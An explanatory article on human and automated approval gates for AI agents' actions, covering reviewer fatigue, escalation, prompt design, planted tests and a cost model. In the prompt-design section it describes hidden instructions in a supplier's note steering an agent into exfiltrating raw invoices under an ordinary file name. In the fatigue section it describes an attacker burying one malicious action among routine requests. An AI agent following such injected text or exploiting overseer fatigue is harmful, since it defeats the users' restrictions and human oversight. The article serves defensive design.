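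An automated reviewer can screen actions that the rules and the container don't cover. This step has the strongest support from trials, since Anthropic's reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The reviewer also needs a way to escalate requests it can't judge.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a study from November 2026, shows how useful this third answer could be. Its monitor tracks where an agent's data came from and returns "allowed", "violation" or, when its records are incomplete, "unknown". At 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's rules, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" at six. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. A person who examined only the eight unknown cases would have found that six were real violations. Violations would be much rarer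 in ordinary work, so that proportion would be lower, but the person would still be reviewing cases where the monitor's records were incomplete.

A person who is sent too many actions to approve tires. Turan simulated this in June 2026 with the 125 actions, having labelled 83 of them as dangerous. A language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a chosen score went to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a fixed number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each request until it reached 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the chance was 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

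| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending every action to the reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending fewer. At the safest setting, some dangerous actions ran without review, but the reviewer was less tired when checking the rest.

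Turan states that the fatigue curve was assumed, not fitted to measurements of real people, and the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers. If a break restored full attention, a reviewer who rested after every 25 requests would catch everything in this model, so it is as much an argument for breaks or extra reviewers as for fewer requests. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a curve fitted to them would start far lower. The simulation is best read as a warning that more review can make a system less safe, and a company can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

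In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the policy sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100. With 250, it succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy. Sending the reviewer fewer requests only delays the attack, so a company also needs to limit how many requests one agent can make.

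### An owner, a deputy and a deadline

Each remaining request should go to one named owner. If the owner doesn't answer within a set time, the request should move to a named deputy. Sending it to both at once could make each less careful, by analogy with the experiments on shared monitoring.

If neither person answers, the gate should block the request. AWS likewise advises companies to pass an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, or to use a safe default, which typically means blocking it. Approving on timeout would turn the gate into what Baum and Laux call a switch, where the process goes ahead unless someone stops it.

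If the owner misses the deadline for 10% of requests and the deputy misses it for 10% of those passed on, only 1% of requests time out. But if both work the same hours in the same city, the deputy will also be asleep for nearly all the requests the owner misses at night. A deputy in another time zone would help more than a second deputy in the same office.

Refusing unanswered requests by default is a mistake when the delay itself causes harm. If a shop can't take orders, it loses money every minute that a request to restart the order system goes unanswered. The owner should decide in advance what the agent may do without an answer in such cases, for instance that it may restart the service once and must then wait. Deadlines and defaults are matters of judgement, and the right deadline depends on how much harm a delay would do.

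### What the prompt should show

For the shop's deletion, the owner needs four facts.

| Fact | What the prompt shows |
|---|---|
| Effect | Deletes 412 accounts, nine of which placed an order this month |
| Scope | The live customer database |
| Reason | The user wrote: "Remove the test accounts" |
| Means of undoing it | Restore last night's backup, which loses today's orders |

The first row comes from the trial run on a copy of the database. The third quotes the user rather than the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will give a reason that fits the misunderstanding.

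The November 2026 study is the best evidence on what an approval prompt should contain. It examines harm that no single request reveals. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a conventional prompt gives the approver no reason to refuse.

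The researchers designed a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction and states the combined effect of the agent's steps. In this case, the attachment contains raw invoice rows and will go to the auditor. The prompt links each claim to the recorded events behind it, but leaves the approver to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four prompts. The third and fourth prompts contained the same facts, but the third listed them in time order and the fourth organised them around the consequence.

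| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organising the facts may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the study can't rule out that the layout made no difference. Organising the facts did save about five seconds per decision.

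People refused more legitimate requests as the prompts improved, but suspicion alone doesn't explain the higher catch rate. Under signal detection theory, if people with the short description had raised their catch rate from 45% to 76% only by becoming more suspicious, they would have refused about 29% of legitimate requests. People with the consequence-oriented prompt refused only 14%, so they were better at telling legitimate requests from those they should refuse.

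When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the consequence statement did no better than the log, and people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each. Every statement in the trial was correct. A wrong statement in a confident tone could mislead people, as a wrong prompt misled Skitka's students, and the researchers call for a study to test this. The trial was small, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

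### Confirming an action or taking it over

With a yes-or-no prompt, the shop's owner must either delete nine real customers or stop a useful cleanup. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes this kind of prompt and an alternative. With "user confirmation", the person sees the action and its details, and the agent carries it out if they answer yes. With "return of control", the agent hands the prepared action back to the application, which lets the person edit it before carrying it out.

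In the example, an employee asks an agent for three days off. Under user confirmation, she can only accept or reject the dates. Under return of control, she sees a form, notices that the leave starts on a Sunday and corrects the date. The shop's owner could similarly remove the nine customers from the list and approve the other 403 deletions.

Editing creates its own risk because the agent checked only the original request. If the employee has five days of leave and changes her request from three days to 100, only the application can stop her. An edited request should therefore go through the rules and the automated reviewer again.

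AWS argues that return of control makes requests more accurate, but it supports this with a worked example, not a trial. People may read a form more closely when they can edit it, though they can also press "submit" without looking. The extra programming is easiest to justify where requests often need only small corrections. For a simple action with nothing to edit, confirmation is enough.

For the few requests that could do the most damage, the owner could also write down the expected effect before seeing the actual one, as in the cognitive forcing experiments.

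### Binding the approval and keeping a record

An approval should cover only the action the owner saw. The gate can compute a short code from the command, its target and the list of affected accounts, then compute it again just before the action runs. If a tenth account has received an order in the meantime, the list will be different, the codes won't match and the gate will ask again. (A similar comparison decides which repeated requests an old answer may cover.)

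The November 2026 study cites research showing that the action a coding agent executes can differ from the one its user approved, but the remedy is supported more by logic than by trials. Caper avoids this gap in another way, by running the command before its model decides, so that approval only keeps the result. A live database can't be frozen like this while its owner is away.

The record should include who decided, what they decided, and when they received and answered the request. AWS recommends recording all of this, along with any transfer to a deputy. It also advises companies to store the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer. The record should also include the prompt exactly as the owner saw it. If the prompt left out the nine customers, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed it, but a log with only the owner's name and a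 "yes" would make the owner look responsible.

A log doesn't prevent harm unless someone uses it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for approvers whose review time falls while their approval rate stays the same, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Both could be early signs of fatigue, but they could also come from growing skill. An approver who knows that managers measure review time can also inflate it by leaving a prompt open while doing something else.

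Turan suggests using the log to write rules that allow actions reviewers always approve and restrict harmful actions that got through. Allowing actions without review is the riskier use, because reviewers may have approved them only out of fatigue. An expert should re-examine a sample of those requests before the company stops requiring approval for them.

### Planting test requests

To measure the catch rate, the company can plant harmful requests, much as airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The system records the screener's response and displays a message revealing that the weapon was a test. The airport learns how often screeners notice weapons, which it couldn't learn from real traffic because too few bags contain one.

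Screening closely resembles approval, but a screener has to recognise an object that is visible in the picture, while an approver may have to work out an effect that the prompt doesn't mention. Planted tests at an approval gate therefore measure the prompt and the approver together. They can show a company whether the gate works, but it would be unfair to discipline an approver for missing something the prompt left out.

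A planted test request must be unable to run even if the approver accepts it, as was the case in Anthropic's trial. The approver should learn immediately after answering that it was a test, because someone who believes the attack was real may start shutting down systems. To test the whole path, the request has to be planted before the automated reviewer, since one planted after it tests only the person.

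Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But one miss is weak evidence that an approver is doing badly, because someone who catches 80% of harmful requests will miss one test in five. A company that retrains people after every miss will retrain its best approvers too.

Measuring an approver's catch rate reliably takes a long time when few requests reach a person. Suppose an approver sees 50 real requests a week, plus one planted by the company as a test. After a year, the approver has caught 26 of the 52 tests. The best estimate of the catch rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 37% and 63%. Pooling several approvers' results would give a more precise figure for the approval gate as a whole, but not for any one approver.

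Besides increasing false refusals, the tests may feel like a trap to approvers, and the results can end up in performance reviews. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start to work towards the measure instead of the goal. For example, if the planted requests all resemble each other, approvers can learn to spot tests without getting better at spotting harm.

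### Two thousand requests a week

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 requests a week. Ten are harmful, and five of those would do irreversible damage. At first, one approver answers every request and catches 14% of the harmful ones, about the same share as Anthropic's testers caught. On average, 4.3 of the five requests that would do irreversible damage get through each week.

The company then builds a path like the one described here. It sorts the requests correctly, so the 1,500 reversible ones, including five harmful ones, run in containers. An automated reviewer screens the 500 irreversible requests and stops four of the five harmful ones, or 80%, slightly below the 89% in Anthropic's trial. The reviewer passes 50 requests to a person. The remaining harmful request is among those 50 in half of the weeks, and the automated reviewer allows it in the rest.

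If the person catches half of the harmful requests they see, the chance of stopping the remaining harm is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which leaves 0.75 irreversible harms a week. If they catch 5%, 0.975 harms a week remain.

| Arrangement | Irreversible harms a week |
|---|---|
| One approver answers all 2,000 prompts | 4.3 |
| Sorting, containers and automated reviewer, with no person | 1.0 |
| The same, with a person who catches 5% | 0.975 |
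| The same, with a person who catches 50% | 0.75 |
| The same, with a person who catches everything they see | 0.5 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the automated reviewer, which brings the figure down from 4.3 to 1.0. Even a perfect approver could only halve what is left, because half of the remaining harm never reaches them. If the reviewer stopped 90% of irreversible harms instead of 80%, and the approver still caught 50% of the harms that reached them, the figure would fall from 0.75 to about 0.38. Improving the reviewer may therefore reduce harm more than training the approver.

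The low human catch rate is plausible, since people in Anthropic's trial refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer had missed. The 50% rate is a hopeful guess. The consequence-oriented prompt did better than that, but half of the requests in its trial were unsafe. Here only about one request in a hundred is harmful, and the person sees one about once a fortnight, so rarity remains a problem even though the number of prompts has fallen by a factor of 40.

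The person now has far more time for each request. At 16 seconds each, the median for the short prompt, 2,000 prompts take about nine hours a week. The same nine hours would allow almost 11 minutes for each of 50 requests, enough to open the list of affected accounts and call a colleague. The person doesn't have to spend that long, and at 33 seconds each the 50 requests take less than half an hour.

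The number of false blocks depends heavily on the reviewer's settings. The reviewer checks 495 harmless requests a week. At the 0.4% false-block rate in Anthropic's March tests, it would block about two of them, but at the 8.5% rate of Anthropic's quick first stage, it would block 42. The agent can often find another way, but if every false block went to the owner, 42 a week would nearly double the owner's work. The owner will also wrongly refuse some requests. If they refuse 14% of harmless ones, as people did with the consequence-oriented prompt, that adds about seven false refusals a week.

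Containers do not catch the five reversible harms, so all five happen inside a container, compared with the 4.3 that got past the original approver. The company gains only if someone, or a system like Caper, examines the effects before the results leave the container. Otherwise, it has removed the approver's weak check without replacing it.

Half an hour of review costs 30 dollars at a dollar a minute. If each irreversible harm costs 10,000 dollars, a reviewer who catches only 5% of the harms they see saves an average of 250 dollars a week, far more than the review costs. If each harm costs 500 dollars, the same reviewer saves only about 12 dollars a week and is not worth the time, but one who catches half saves 125 dollars.

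This calculation leaves out what a person does besides catching harm. The owner knows what the company meant by "test accounts", can correct a request that is nearly right, and has the authority to accept a risk that a program should not accept on the company's behalf. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its trial tested quick answers to a stream of prompts, which is a different task from slowly examining a few important changes.

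The result is most sensitive to the first step, sorting. If the rules wrongly classify one of the five irreversible requests as reversible, and its effects escape the container, that harm gets through every week. The reviewer stops four-fifths of the other four, and a person who catches 50% reduces the remainder to 0.6, for a total of 1.6 harms a week, more than twice the original 0.75. One such mistake adds nearly four times as much harm as replacing a good approver with one who barely reads.
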